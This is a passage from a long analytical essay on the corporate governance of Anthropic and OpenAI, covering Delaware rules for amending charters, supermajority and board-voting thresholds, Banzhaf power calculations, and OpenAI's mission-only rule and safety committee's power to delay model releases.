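Anthropic would hardly need that defense while the Trust kept its majority, because a buyer who won all three shareholder seats would still face four directors chosen by the Trust. Staggering would then mostly protect the three shareholder-elected directors from the shareholders.

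The default rule for staggered boards could also restrict the Trust. If it applied to all seven directors, the Trust could remove its own directors only for cause, and could not dismiss one for being too deferential to management. Anthropic can avoid this by preserving the Trust's right of removal in its certificate of incorporation, which Delaware law permits.

Staggering would matter most if the Trust's Class T share disappeared as well, which Anthropic's filing also provides for. Shareholders would then presumably elect all seven directors, perhaps in groups of two, two and three. A buyer with most of the votes could win at most three seats at the first annual meeting and would have to wait about a year for a majority.

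## The votes needed to change or override the arrangement

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose four of Anthropic's directors only while its Class T share exists and keeps its present terms. The OpenAI Foundation depends on its Class N stock in the same way. The security of each right depends on the vote needed to abolish it. At Anthropic, the required vote has changed several times since 2023, and the November 2026 offering changed who can win it. At OpenAI, the Foundation's board makes the final decision.

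### Delaware's rules on changing a charter

By default, only the board can propose a charter amendment, which then needs a majority of all outstanding votes. Even holders of 99% of Anthropic's votes could not amend the charter if the board refused to propose the change, and they cannot simply replace the board, because the Trust elects most of it.

Section 102(b)(4) of Delaware's corporate code lets a charter require a larger vote than the default from all shareholders, one class or the directors. Section 242(b) prohibits repealing a supermajority requirement with a smaller vote than it requires. It also gives a class a vote on amendments that would harm it, even if the class has no other voting rights.

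Delaware's Supreme Court read the right to a class vote narrowly in January 2024, when it ruled against holders of non-voting stock in Fox and Snap who wanted one on amendments shielding officers from some lawsuits. The court reasoned that every shareholder had the right to sue officers, so losing it did not damage a special right of one class. By that logic, an amendment ending the Trust's right to elect directors would need the Trust's approval, but an amendment rewriting Anthropic's stated purpose probably would not.

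A company can use a merger to avoid the class vote. If it merges into a shell company with a different charter, the special rights in the old charter can disappear, and by default the merger needs only board approval and a majority of the outstanding votes. Lawyers who want to prevent this expressly include mergers in the terms that require a class vote. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), preferred shareholders won the right to vote on a merger because their terms covered harmful changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

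Until July 2020, a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) needed approval from two-thirds of its voting stock to drop that status or change the public benefit named in its charter. Lawmakers then removed that requirement, and the ordinary majority now applies unless the charter sets a higher threshold. The same reform made PBC status easier to adopt.

### The failsafe of 2023

Anthropic never meant the Trust to be permanent in every detail. Morley and colleagues, who drafted the arrangement, describe three ways to make a material change to the Trust or its rights:

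1. the trustees and the company's stockholders agree;
2. the trustees and the company's directors agree, but only until the Trust can elect a majority of the board;
3. a supermajority of stockholders approves the change without the trustees.

The time limit on agreement between trustees and directors makes sense. Without it, once the trustees could choose most of the directors, they would have been close to negotiating with themselves, and the two groups could have expanded the Trust's powers without asking any investor.

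The supermajority vote is the "failsafe". Anthropic said in 2023 that the Trust was an experiment and that few people get a new structure right at the first attempt. If the trustees misused their position or the design worked badly, someone had to be able to fix it without their permission. Anthropic expected to make most adjustments through the other routes. It also planned to raise the required supermajority as the Trust gained seats, because it expected there would be less left to correct and more at stake.

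That announcement did not give the percentages, which became widely known in June 2024, when Zach Stein-Perlman (*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*) obtained the charter from the state of Delaware. The charter's "Transfer Approval Threshold" could be met in two ways. Both became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust's right to a board majority took effect.

| Period | Single vote | Alternative: all of these groups |
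|---|---|---|
| Before November 2025 | 75% of the general vote | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock |
| From November 2025 | 85% of the general vote | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |

The alternative could require far fewer votes than the headline 85%. In a hypothetical company with 100 votes, founders hold 40, Series A investors 20, later investors 30 and employees 10. Under the earlier rule, 48 votes would have been enough, made up of 21 from founders, 11 from Series A investors and 16 from later investors. Under the later rule, 63 votes would be needed, still well below 85.

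The alternative required agreement among the founders and both sets of investors, whose interests differed. The 2021 Series A investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk, so at least some of them had reasons other than profit to care about the Trust. The count also excluded non-voting preferred stock and any votes attached to the Trust's own share.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* also found that 75% of the board had to approve a change to the Class T provisions, even if the threshold was met. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so once the Trust had filled three seats, at least two of its choices would have had to agree. On today's board of seven, the same rule would require six directors, including at least three of the Trust's four.

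A charter amendment needs the board's approval, and the trustees elect most of the board, which is hard to reconcile with a failsafe that is supposed to work against the trustees' wishes. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic's public description might cover the trust agreement, the contract that governs the Trust internally, as well as the charter. The lawyers' account supports this reading, since it describes one harmonized set of amendment procedures for the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the Trust and the company.

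If stockholders could rewrite the trust agreement by themselves, they could get around the board in two stages. They would first change who the trustees are or how they must vote the Class T share. The trustees could then elect directors willing to propose the charter amendment. The board requirement would slow this process, perhaps considerably, but would not make it impossible.

### Was the Trust powerless?

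Before he saw the charter, Stein-Perlman had argued that the Trust might be powerless. If stockholders could abolish it whenever it displeased them, the trustees would know this and might avoid displeasing them, so the failsafe could work without being invoked. Meanwhile, Anthropic could cite the Trust as evidence that it would put safety ahead of profit, and no outsider could check whether the trustees were free to act.

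*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* restates his objections, which went beyond the missing percentages. The trust agreement allowed the company and certain long-standing stockholders to "enforce" the Trust, which sounded to him like an easy way to subvert it. Documents he could not see might also have contained damaging clauses. The Trust had been due to elect its first director in September 2023 but did not announce one until May 2024.

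He called the absence of anything alarming in the charter "a small positive update" but kept his concerns. In later comments, he said someone independent of Anthropic had told him that enforcement clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the trust's rules, though he had not verified this. He also tentatively judged the thresholds "super reasonable" after looking into who might hold which shares. He still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least to let an outsider he trusted read it and report any serious problems.

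The reassurance about enforcement seems right, because suing trustees to make them follow the existing terms is different from changing those terms. But the terms are broad enough to argue over. Morley and colleagues explain that trustees must use their powers to see that the company combines profit with its mission. A stockholder could therefore claim that trustees who cost the company a fortune had neglected half of their job. Such a claim might well fail, but it could still make cautious trustees more cautious.

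The charter required an 85% vote, which is hard to win, or an alternative route that gave the founders and the Series A investors a veto each. Amazon and Google, which looked like the most likely investors to override the Trust, have no general vote from their main holdings. So the strongest criticism, that profit-minded investors could remove the Trust at will, is wrong. A weaker criticism still holds, because the founders and a broad coalition of investors could have overridden the Trust together. A dispute serious enough to unite them is the kind in which an independent Trust would be useful.

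### The charter of September 2026 and the prospectus

Anthropic amended its charter again in September 2026, while preparing to go public. loops found a mechanism for turning the Class T share into ordinary common stock that required both the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. Since other shareholders could not override the Trust under the charter, loops concluded that any power to do so must be in the trust agreement.

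The need for the Trust's consent was probably not new. Stein-Perlman had read the same clause in the 2024 charter to mean that Class T stock would last forever unless the Trust chose to convert it. Another clause seemed to bar Anthropic from disempowering the holder while the stock existed. He could not reconcile this with the amendment thresholds elsewhere in the document, and thought he had probably misunderstood it. The two may be consistent if the conversion clause protected the share itself and the thresholds governed amendments to the clauses defining its powers. In that case, an amendment could take away the share's right to elect directors, leaving the Trust with a share of little use.

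The Trust also has a right to advance notice of large stock transfers. The 2024 charter required five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the total votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%. With the threshold at half, a buyer assembling votes against the Trust could buy 20% from one holder and 20% from another without triggering the notice requirement. Five days would also leave little time for trustees who had to consult lawyers and could not directly instruct their directors, who exercise their own judgment.

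The rules governing the Trust were still undisclosed on October 22, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article. Anthropic filed its prospectus four days later, which ended the main complaint about secrecy. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements among the 33 exhibits, along with five charter and bylaw documents.

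Rijo's list includes a stockholders' agreement but nothing called the Voting Agreement, which may limit how the Trust uses its share. The list also does not name the separate contract on the trustees' access to company information and resources that Anthropic's outside lawyers described in 2023. The Voting Agreement and this contract may each have ended, been renamed or become part of another exhibit. The redactions Rijo describes are in the commercial agreements and cover matters such as chip prices and revenue targets.

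The old thresholds are also a poor guide to the rules after the offering. The 85% rule was part of a charter with Series A and other preferred stock. Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, so the alternative route cannot have survived in its old form, and the percentage required for the single-vote route may have changed. The charter and trust agreement filed with the prospectus set any supermajority that now applies, though commentators still repeat the 2024 figures.

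The prospectus and the Delaware code together establish some of the current requirements. To weaken the Class T share by amending the charter, the board must propose the amendment, stockholders must approve it in the general vote, and the Trust must consent, because it is the only holder of Class T and the amendment would harm that class's rights. A special clause could add requirements. Stockholders could remove the need for the Trust's consent only by gaining control of the Trust through the trust agreement or by merging the company in a way the charter did not anticipate.

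### What 50.1% of the vote does to a supermajority

The founders' Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, which changes the meaning of any threshold measured against that vote. If the founders are in favor and the threshold is *T* percent, the share of the other votes they need is

(*T* − 50.1) ÷ 49.9

For an 85% threshold, they need another 34.9 percentage points out of the remaining 49.9, or about 70% of the other votes.

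The founders also own Class A stock, so the real figures are lower. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Amazon, Google and the fund hold about a third of these as non-voting shares. That leaves around 11 billion Class A shares. Seven founders with about 240 million each would own roughly 15% of them.

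| Threshold | Share of other votes needed if Class F is in favor | Share needed if the founders' Class A stock is in favor too |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | None | None |
| Two-thirds | 33% | About 21% |
| 75% | 50% | About 41% |
| 85% | 70% | About 65% |

Dario Amodei can add a little more. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that give him the votes of charities that own Anthropic stock.

The founders can now block any majority or supermajority of the general vote, because everyone else together has 49.9%. Under the old charter, they could block an 85% vote only if they held more than 15% of the votes. A failsafe measured by the general vote would therefore protect investors from the Trust only when the founders agreed that investors needed protection.

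All this assumes that the Class F votes count. The old threshold excluded votes attached to the Trust's share, and a new one could exclude the founders' Class F votes in the same way. Which votes are counted may matter more than the percentage required. In an 85% vote of Class A stock alone, the founders would hold about 15% of the votes instead of more than half.

The simple majority is the only threshold in the table that is Delaware's default today. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote to leave PBC status, and OpenAI uses that threshold for removing directors. The 75% and 85% figures come from Anthropic's charters before the offering.

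A simple majority is the default threshold for changing Anthropic's public purpose. Before 2020, founders with 50.1% of the votes would have needed a third of the remaining votes to abandon PBC status. Now their share is enough once the board has proposed the change. The Fox and Snap ruling suggests that the Trust would probably have no class vote. In 2024, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found special thresholds for changing the Class T provisions and the article on amendments, but the post does not mention any for the article stating the public benefit.

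The Trust would then depend on its directors, who could refuse to propose the amendment if all four of their seats were filled. If one seat were empty, the vote could tie, and the chief executive might be able to break the tie. Anthropic could prevent this by requiring a higher voting threshold or the Trust's consent. There is no sign that the founders want to abandon the purpose they wrote, but a rule that depends on their continued goodwill offers less protection than the Trust was designed to provide.

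### Can the founders and employees overrule the Trust?

Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely and the Trust to take over only after enough of them leave. His claim that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust holds for the designated director's seat, but not necessarily for abolishing the Trust's rights.

The founders can supply a simple majority of the general vote on their own, so they do not need employees' votes for that. A charter amendment also needs a proposal from the board and the Trust's consent as the Class T holder, and employees can supply neither. A board with four Trust directors can decline to propose the amendment, and the Trust can refuse its consent. Employees' Class A shares would help the founders reach a supermajority, but their Class E shares would not by default, because Anthropic says these vote only on "certain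 limited matters".

The main question is therefore whether those matters include changes to the Trust. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. That fits the vote on the designated director, in which employees settle a disagreement between the trustees and the committee. It would also fit a broader clause that lets employees decide when the founders propose a change to the Trust and the trustees object. Mowshowitz would be fully right if the trust agreement or the new charter contained such a clause. Without one, the founders and employees can deny the Trust its fourth director but cannot take away its right to elect the other three.

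Even the narrower power could be a first step, because without a fourth Trust director, the founders' side might win a tied vote to propose an amendment. The Trust's class vote would still protect its own share, but it might not protect the company's purpose or other parts of the charter.

### OpenAI's consent rights

OpenAI relies on consent rights, whereas Anthropic's old charter relied on voting percentages. As long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, OpenAI Group needs its prior written approval for six kinds of decision, which the California Attorney General's memorandum lists. The Foundation can block these decisions no matter how many other shareholders support them. It must also give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to certain changes, which only partly overlap with the six kinds of decision.

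| Decision | Foundation's written approval | 21 days' notice to the attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the Corporate Governance Guidelines | Required | Not listed |
| Amend the charter article that states the mission | Required | Required |
| Sell or merge the company, or sell material assets | Required | Required if control of the company changes |
| Issue more Class N stock | Required | Not listed |
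| Create or issue other stock that votes on directors, with an exception for acquisitions | Required | Not listed |
| Change the charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm | Required | Required if a charter change materially reduces Class N rights |
| Move either headquarters out of California | Not one of the six | Required |

The approval right over changes that harm Class N expressly covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", which closes the loophole known from *Avatex*. The right applies only to disproportionate harm, so it would not cover a change that weakened every class of stock equally. The separate right over the mission article is stronger than anything Delaware law would give the Foundation by default. It makes OpenAI's stated purpose much harder to change against the appointing body's wishes than Anthropic's would be under the default rules.

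The arrangement is weakest at the Foundation, whose board decides whether to give up the Class N stock. The memorandum sets no special majority for that decision, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If they wanted to sell the company or rewrite its mission, they would vote for it as company directors and then approve it as Foundation directors. The consent rights protect the Foundation from Microsoft and other investors, but they protect the mission only if the Foundation's board is prepared to reject proposals from its own members.

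The notice requirement involves an outside party, the attorney general, who can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the transaction. A notice must contain all the material facts, and an incomplete one does not count as filed. The attorney general gets 21 days' notice but no right of approval, so an attorney general who objects would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court, possibly against a deal that lawyers had spent a year preparing. The notice list does not name surrender of the Class N stock, although that would almost certainly count as a change of control.

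OpenAI cannot cancel these commitments by itself, because ending the memorandum takes the written consent of both sides. But a future attorney general could agree to end it, and shareholders and the public would have no vote.

### Protection for mistakes

A high voting threshold protects bad rules as well as good ones. If changing a rule takes 85% of the votes, holders of just over 15% can block the change, whether the rule keeps the trustees independent or keeps a failed group of trustees in office. The people who benefit from a bad rule are also the most likely to vote against repealing it. Anthropic acknowledged this dilemma in 2023, when it wanted an arrangement that would be hard to undo but did not yet know whether the arrangement was good enough to justify that protection.

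Going public makes the problem worse, because many small shareholders never vote. Suppose an amendment to fix a flaw in the arrangement needs 85% of all outstanding votes, the founders support it, and holders of 70% of the other votes take part. Nearly all of those holders would have to vote in favor, so the amendment could fail because of low turnout even if almost nobody opposed it.

High thresholds also do little to prevent changes that every veto holder accepts. The designated-director procedure limits the Trust's right to choose one of its four directors. If Anthropic introduced it through an ordinary charter amendment, Delaware's class-vote rule would have required the Trust's approval, so the trustees presumably agreed to weaken their own position. They may have thought the concession worth making to keep their majority in a listed company. To reverse it, they would need the board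 to propose a repeal and the founders to vote for it.

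## How a board's voting threshold changes the weight of mission-driven directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's four seats on Anthropic's seven-member board give its directors control only if four votes are enough to pass a motion and all four directors vote the same way. If the board required five votes, those four could still block a motion but would need a fifth vote to pass one. OpenAI Group's directors vote under the same Delaware rules. Since the OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them, a higher threshold there would make it easier for a dissenting minority of directors to block their colleagues, but it would not help Microsoft or any other shareholder.

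### What it takes to pass a motion

Section 141(b) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* sets a board's quorum at a majority of its seats, including empty ones. In *Applied Energetics v. Farley*, the last remaining director on a three-seat board had issued himself 25 million shares and given himself a salary of $150,000 a year. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that he had no power to do either, because one director out of three is not a quorum. Anthropic's default quorum therefore stays at four however many seats are empty. If five directors were in office, four would still have to attend, even though three is a majority of five.

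Bylaws can lower the quorum, but not below a third of the seats. On a board of seven, the minimum is three directors, and two of those three could make a decision for the company.

Because a motion needs a majority of the directors present, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Suppose all seven directors attend, three vote yes, two vote no and two abstain. The motion fails because it needed four votes. If the two who abstained had been absent, it would have passed with three votes out of five.

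Directors who join by phone or video count as present, but the board can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing or electronically. Four directors cannot settle a question by email if a fifth objects, so any director can force the others to meet and hear the objection.

A board can also delegate decisions to a committee of one or more directors. The committee may use nearly all of the board's powers, but it cannot change the bylaws, or approve or recommend a merger or most other matters that Delaware law requires stockholders to vote on. An ordinary majority of the board can create a committee, so four allied directors could set up a committee of three from their own group. If only two members attended, they would be a quorum and could act if both agreed. A committee's quorum depends on the members currently serving, so a vacancy does not make it harder to reach.

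Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL. Both hold Trust seats. Under the default rules, a committee of two can act only if both members attend and agree, so either can block a decision.

Companies can depart from majority voting in two ways. Section 141(b) allows either the charter or the bylaws to require more than a majority of directors to approve a decision. Section 141(d) allows the charter, but not the bylaws, to give some directors more votes than others. Those extra votes also count in committees unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise.

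### Four votes or five

Suppose a board has seven directors. Four are mission-driven and always vote together, and the other three also vote as a group. If a motion needs four votes, the mission-driven directors win every time. They can replace the chief executive, set the budget or delay a product, and the other three can only try to persuade them.

If a board has four mission-driven directors and three others, and a motion needs five votes, neither group can pass anything alone and each can block the other's proposals. The fourth mission-driven seat then adds nothing, because three votes are already enough to block. A threshold of six has the same effect.

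How useful a veto is depends on what happens when a vote fails, and a high threshold favors the side that prefers that outcome. If the company needs the approval of five directors to release a new AI model, the mission-driven directors can block the release. But if management can release the model unless five directors vote to stop it, the other three directors can ensure the release goes ahead.

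At most companies, management makes decisions every day without asking the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for Anthropic's management to defer to the board on releases. Without such a requirement, a five-vote threshold would mostly protect management's decisions from the Trust's directors. It would also protect Dario Amodei's job as chief executive, since he and Daniela Amodei would need only one ally to defeat a motion to dismiss him.

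The founders might be able to impose such a threshold themselves. Delaware stockholders can amend a company's bylaws without the board's agreement, and the founders control 50.1% of Anthropic's general vote. In *Frantz Manufacturing v. EAC Industries* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court upheld bylaw changes by a new majority stockholder that allowed the board to act only if every director attended and agreed. Anthropic's charter can prevent this by setting the board's voting threshold or by making the bylaws harder for stockholders to amend, and a charter written to protect the Trust ought to do one or the other.

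### When neither side has four

Anthropic's designated director, whose appointment process can end in an employee vote, may belong to neither side. The other six directors would then be split evenly between the Trust's remaining three and the founders' three.

The Banzhaf index measures how much power each group has in a case like this. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, proposed it in 1965 in a critique of a county board in New York State, where three of the six members had votes that could never change a result. To calculate it, list every combination of groups that could vote yes and win. A group is decisive in a winning combination if the motion would fail without it. The index is then

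(number of winning combinations in which the group is decisive) ÷ (the same number added up for all groups)

| Who votes yes | Votes | Decisive if four votes are needed | Decisive if five votes are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust's three and founders' three | 6 | Both groups | Both groups |
| Trust's three and seventh director | 4 | Both | Motion fails |
| Founders' three and seventh director | 4 | Both | Motion fails |
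| Everyone | 7 | None | Trust's three and founders' three |

If four votes are needed, any two of the three groups can win and no group can win alone. Each group is therefore decisive in two combinations, for a total of six, and has an index of one-third. The seventh director has as much power as three directors who vote together.

If five votes are needed, the Trust's three directors and the founders' three are each decisive as a bloc in two winning combinations, and the seventh director is decisive in none. The index is therefore one-half for each bloc and zero for the seventh director. That director can still speak and vote, but the two blocs have six votes if they agree, and if they disagree, neither can reach five even with the seventh director's vote. The employees' say over the designated seat would then hardly matter, because the director in it could not change any result as long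 as each bloc voted together.

The seventh director would regain power only if the board required unanimity. Each of the three groups would then have a veto and an index of one-third.

The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but directors on real boards often vote in patterns. If the seventh director sided with the founders' three in nine out of ten disputes, the founders' three would win those nine, yet the index would still rate all three groups as equals. It also ignores persuasion, even though a director with one vote and a strong reputation might regularly persuade two others to vote the same way.

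A chair may also get their way without winning a vote, by keeping a question off the agenda or scheduling it for the last ten minutes of a long meeting. Daniela Amodei chairs Anthropic's board. The Trust's directors have a partial counterweight in Reed Hastings, whom KSL identifies as the lead independent director. At most American companies, the lead independent director runs the sessions held without managers and has some say over the agenda.

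### Anthropic's 61% rule

Anthropic's charter once allowed a higher threshold for some board decisions. Sometime between September 2023 and March 2025, the company added a clause to protect its preferred shareholders, who elected Yasmin Razavi. While those shareholders had the right to elect a director, certain matters could require approval from either their director or at least 61% of the directors then serving. The charter did not list these matters but referred to the Investors' Rights Agreement, a private contract.

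The number of directors needed to reach 61% depends on the size of the board.

| Directors serving | Ordinary majority, if all attend | Needed to reach 61% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 |

The Trust was originally due to hold three of five seats, or 60%, so the rule was just strict enough to stop three Trust directors from deciding a listed matter alone. That may not be why the figure was chosen. With six directors, the rule made no difference at a fully attended meeting. With seven, it would have made a difference again, because four of seven is only 57%.

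The rule did not give Razavi a veto. On a board of seven, four Trust directors voting together would have needed one more vote. Razavi's vote would have satisfied the first alternative, and a vote from either of the Amodeis would have satisfied the second by bringing the total to five. If the Amodeis voted as a pair and Razavi voted separately, the Banzhaf power index would be 60% for the Trust's four directors and 20% each for Razavi and the pair. Under an ordinary majority, the Trust's four would have had 100%.

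How much this mattered depends on what was on the private list. Investors in start-ups often ask for a say over hiring and dismissing senior executives. If Anthropic's agreement covered those decisions, the Trust's directors could not have replaced the chief executive without the support of someone the Trust had not chosen.

The 61% rule was gone from the charter by September 2026, according to loops. The charter still gave the investors' director one special power, concerning dilution. The board could issue new stock by a simple majority, but doing so for certain purposes, such as new employee stock options, without that director's approval triggered protections for existing investors. loops thought the Investors' Rights Agreement probably gave the director further powers.

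The November offering almost certainly ended what remained of the rule, since it ended the investors' right to elect a director. Anthropic could still promise an investor by contract to seek approval before taking particular steps. But section 141(b) requires any higher threshold for the board's own votes to appear in the charter or bylaws, so a contract alone could not restore the 61% rule.

### A chief executive with a second vote

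The chief executive's second vote, which breaks ties, outlasted the 61% rule and was still in Anthropic's charter in October 2026.

There cannot be a tie if all seven directors vote yes or no, but Anthropic has twice had an even number of directors. When Liddell joined, Anthropic listed five existing directors: the two Amodeis, Razavi, Jay Kreps and Hastings. If the Trust chose Liddell, as loops infers, the board then had three Trust directors and three others. Narasimhan's later appointment gave the Trust a fourth director, but Kreps's resignation in May 2026 brought the split back to three and three.

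With a split like that, the tie-break gives the chief executive's side four votes out of seven, as if he had taken over the empty Trust seat. Four united Trust directors would have had a Banzhaf index of 100% on ordinary matters before Kreps left, but the remaining three would have had zero afterward, even if united. A Trust director who missed a meeting could cause the same reversal for a day, although directors can easily avoid this by joining by video.

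The chief executive lost his second vote if he had a conflict of interest, and a motion to dismiss him would surely count as one. With six directors in office, the outcome could then depend on who was in the room:

- If he attended without voting, six directors would be present and the Trust's three would be one vote short.
- If he left, five would be present and the Trust's three could dismiss him.
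- If Daniela Amodei and Razavi left too, only three would remain, which is not a quorum, so the board could not act.

Under the default vacancy rule, which Counsel Stack reproduces, two of the three remaining Trust directors could have gotten their side out of this position quickly by appointing a fourth, unless the charter reserved the choice for the trustees.

Anthropic planned a new charter for the offering, so the tie-break may not have survived. If it did, the Trust needs to keep all four of its seats filled. Without it, a tied motion fails, which still favors management on most questions but would stop the founders' side from passing its own proposals.

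Press reports in 2025 said that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had given her a deciding vote on its board. A deciding vote can mean a tie-break like Anthropic's, which matters only when the other votes are evenly split. It can also mean enough votes to outvote everyone else combined. If six directors have one vote each and the chief executive has seven, the chief executive holds seven of the 13 votes and has a Banzhaf index of 100%.

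Section 141(d) permits both versions. Under the second, a trust or foundation could choose six of seven directors and still be unable to pass or block anything. The extra votes would also protect the chief executive's job, unless the charter suspended them in a conflict of interest. Anthropic could introduce such votes only by amending its charter, and the Trust's directors could refuse to propose that amendment as long as they had enough votes.

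### Why the four may not vote together

These calculations assume that directors vote with whoever chose them, but under Delaware law directors owe their loyalty to the corporation and all of its stockholders. In *Phillips v. Insituform* (1987), the Court of Chancery held that directors elected by one class of stock owe no special duty to that class.

In *In re Trados* (2013), a Delaware court reviewed the $60 million sale of Trados, a software company. Managers and preferred shareholders received all the money, leaving common shareholders with nothing. Most of the directors who approved the sale were managers who benefited from it or had ties to the preferred shareholders. The judge therefore required the directors to prove that the deal was fair, the strictest test in Delaware company law. They won only because the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale.

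Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, so a Trust-elected director would not usually face a conflict arising from the trustees' finances. But the director still has the same basic duty as other directors, and would neglect it by voting to delay a product only because the trustees wanted a delay. The director could vote for that delay after weighing investors' financial interests, the people affected and the company's public purpose.

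Razavi and the Amodeis must balance those three interests too. A mission-driven director at Anthropic has no stronger legal duty to the mission than the other directors, and the Trust can only try to choose people who will give the mission more weight. (At OpenAI Group, the rule that excludes shareholders' financial interests from safety decisions applies to every director.) Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the Trust's role as helping to ensure that the company "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation", so the Trust is not meant to pursue safety regardless of the company's other goals. A Trust-elected director who votes with management may be doing what the trustees hoped for.

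Directors also depend on management for most of what they know about the company. The two Amodeis work there full time, while the Trust's directors come from outside. If executives present test results showing a model is safe to release, the outside directors can ask questions or hire their own experts, but they cannot easily repeat the tests. The trustees may not be able to help much with technical questions either. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

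Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on information from the company's officers and employees, or on suitable experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. This protection is sensible, because nobody could oversee a large company while checking every figure personally. But it means a director who accepts a mistaken safety report has little to fear from a lawsuit, while one who rejects the report has to find reasons that will persuade at least three colleagues.

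The Trust's majority is fragile if its directors vote independently. If the other three directors vote as a bloc and a motion needs four votes, the bloc has to persuade only one Trust director, while the Trust directors must all agree to win without the bloc. The bloc is decisive in 14 winning combinations and each of the four Trust directors in two, for a total of 22. The bloc's Banzhaf index, which is its share of that total, is therefore 64%, compared with 9% for each Trust director.

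A threshold of five would help the Trust's directors in this situation because the other three would have to persuade two of them. The bloc's index would fall to 48%, with 13% for each Trust director. Supermajority rules therefore give mission-driven directors some protection when they are divided, although they take control away from them when they are united.

The founders' side might also split, since Razavi, who works for an investment firm, could disagree with the founders about spending or risk. If she and the four Trust directors all voted independently, the Amodeis would need two of those five to pass a motion. Their joint index would be one-third, and each of the others would have about 13%.

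## Safety decisions taken outside the ordinary board vote

The directors of OpenAI Group must follow a special rule when they decide safety and security issues, and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can block some of the company's actions even if the company's board approves them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no known equivalent power. It chooses directors, receives advance notice of some decisions and gives advice.

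### The mission-only rule

OpenAI Group's directors decide most questions by balancing the three interests that every public benefit corporation (PBC) must consider. On safety and security issues, however, the company's certificate allows them to consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The California Attorney General's memorandum bars them from considering "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" on these issues.

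If delaying a risky model would cost OpenAI $5 billion in sales, the ordinary rule would let a director weigh that loss against the danger and vote for release. Under the mission-only rule, the director could not count the shareholders' loss but could still argue that OpenAI needs the money to pursue its mission, which would be hard for an outsider to disprove.

The rule covers the company's board and the members of the SSC. As worded in the memorandum, it may not cover Sam Altman when he approves a release, because he does that as chief executive and not as a director. It is even less likely to cover engineers deciding whether to stop a test.

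The memorandum does not define "safety and security" either. Protecting a model from theft clearly qualifies and setting its price clearly doesn't, but a military contract might or might not. In 2025, Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission.

The rule also raises a legal question because it departs from the balancing duty in Delaware's PBC law. The memorandum cites section 141(a) of the corporate code, which lets a certificate change how a company is managed, but no Delaware court appears to have decided whether that section is enough to displace the duty. Delaware's attorney general negotiated the rule, so a challenge would more likely come from a shareholder.

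### How a release decision reaches the SSC

The SSC belongs to the Foundation's board, which set out the committee's powers in a written resolution in September 2024. The memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the resolution or the contract.

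The early stages of a release follow OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. Under the April 2025 version, a decision goes through four steps:

1. Staff test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well.
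2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, recommends safeguards.
3. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. The final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release belongs to Altman or someone he designates, Stokel-Walker reports.
4. The SSC oversees these decisions. It can demand further safeguards or halt the release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

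It makes a large difference whether the SSC must approve a release or can only stop one. If its approval is required, a model waits until the committee has met and agreed. Otherwise, the model goes out unless the committee acts in time, which is harder for part-time directors. The phrase "effective approval right" suggests that approval is required, but only the unpublished contract could confirm this.

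The memorandum sets no voting threshold for the committee. If the usual majority rule applies, its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot halt a release alone.

As an observer, Kolter may also attend meetings of the company's board committees. He must receive the information the board regularly receives and anything else it receives about AI safety and security, so he should know as much as the company's directors. But if executives don't tell the board about a worrying test, this rule doesn't require them to tell Kolter. The Foundation can also request access to OpenAI's research, models and employees, but it first has to know what to ask for.

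### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the trial transcript, in which Kolter said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He added that its questions and data requests before a final review had delayed other models many times.

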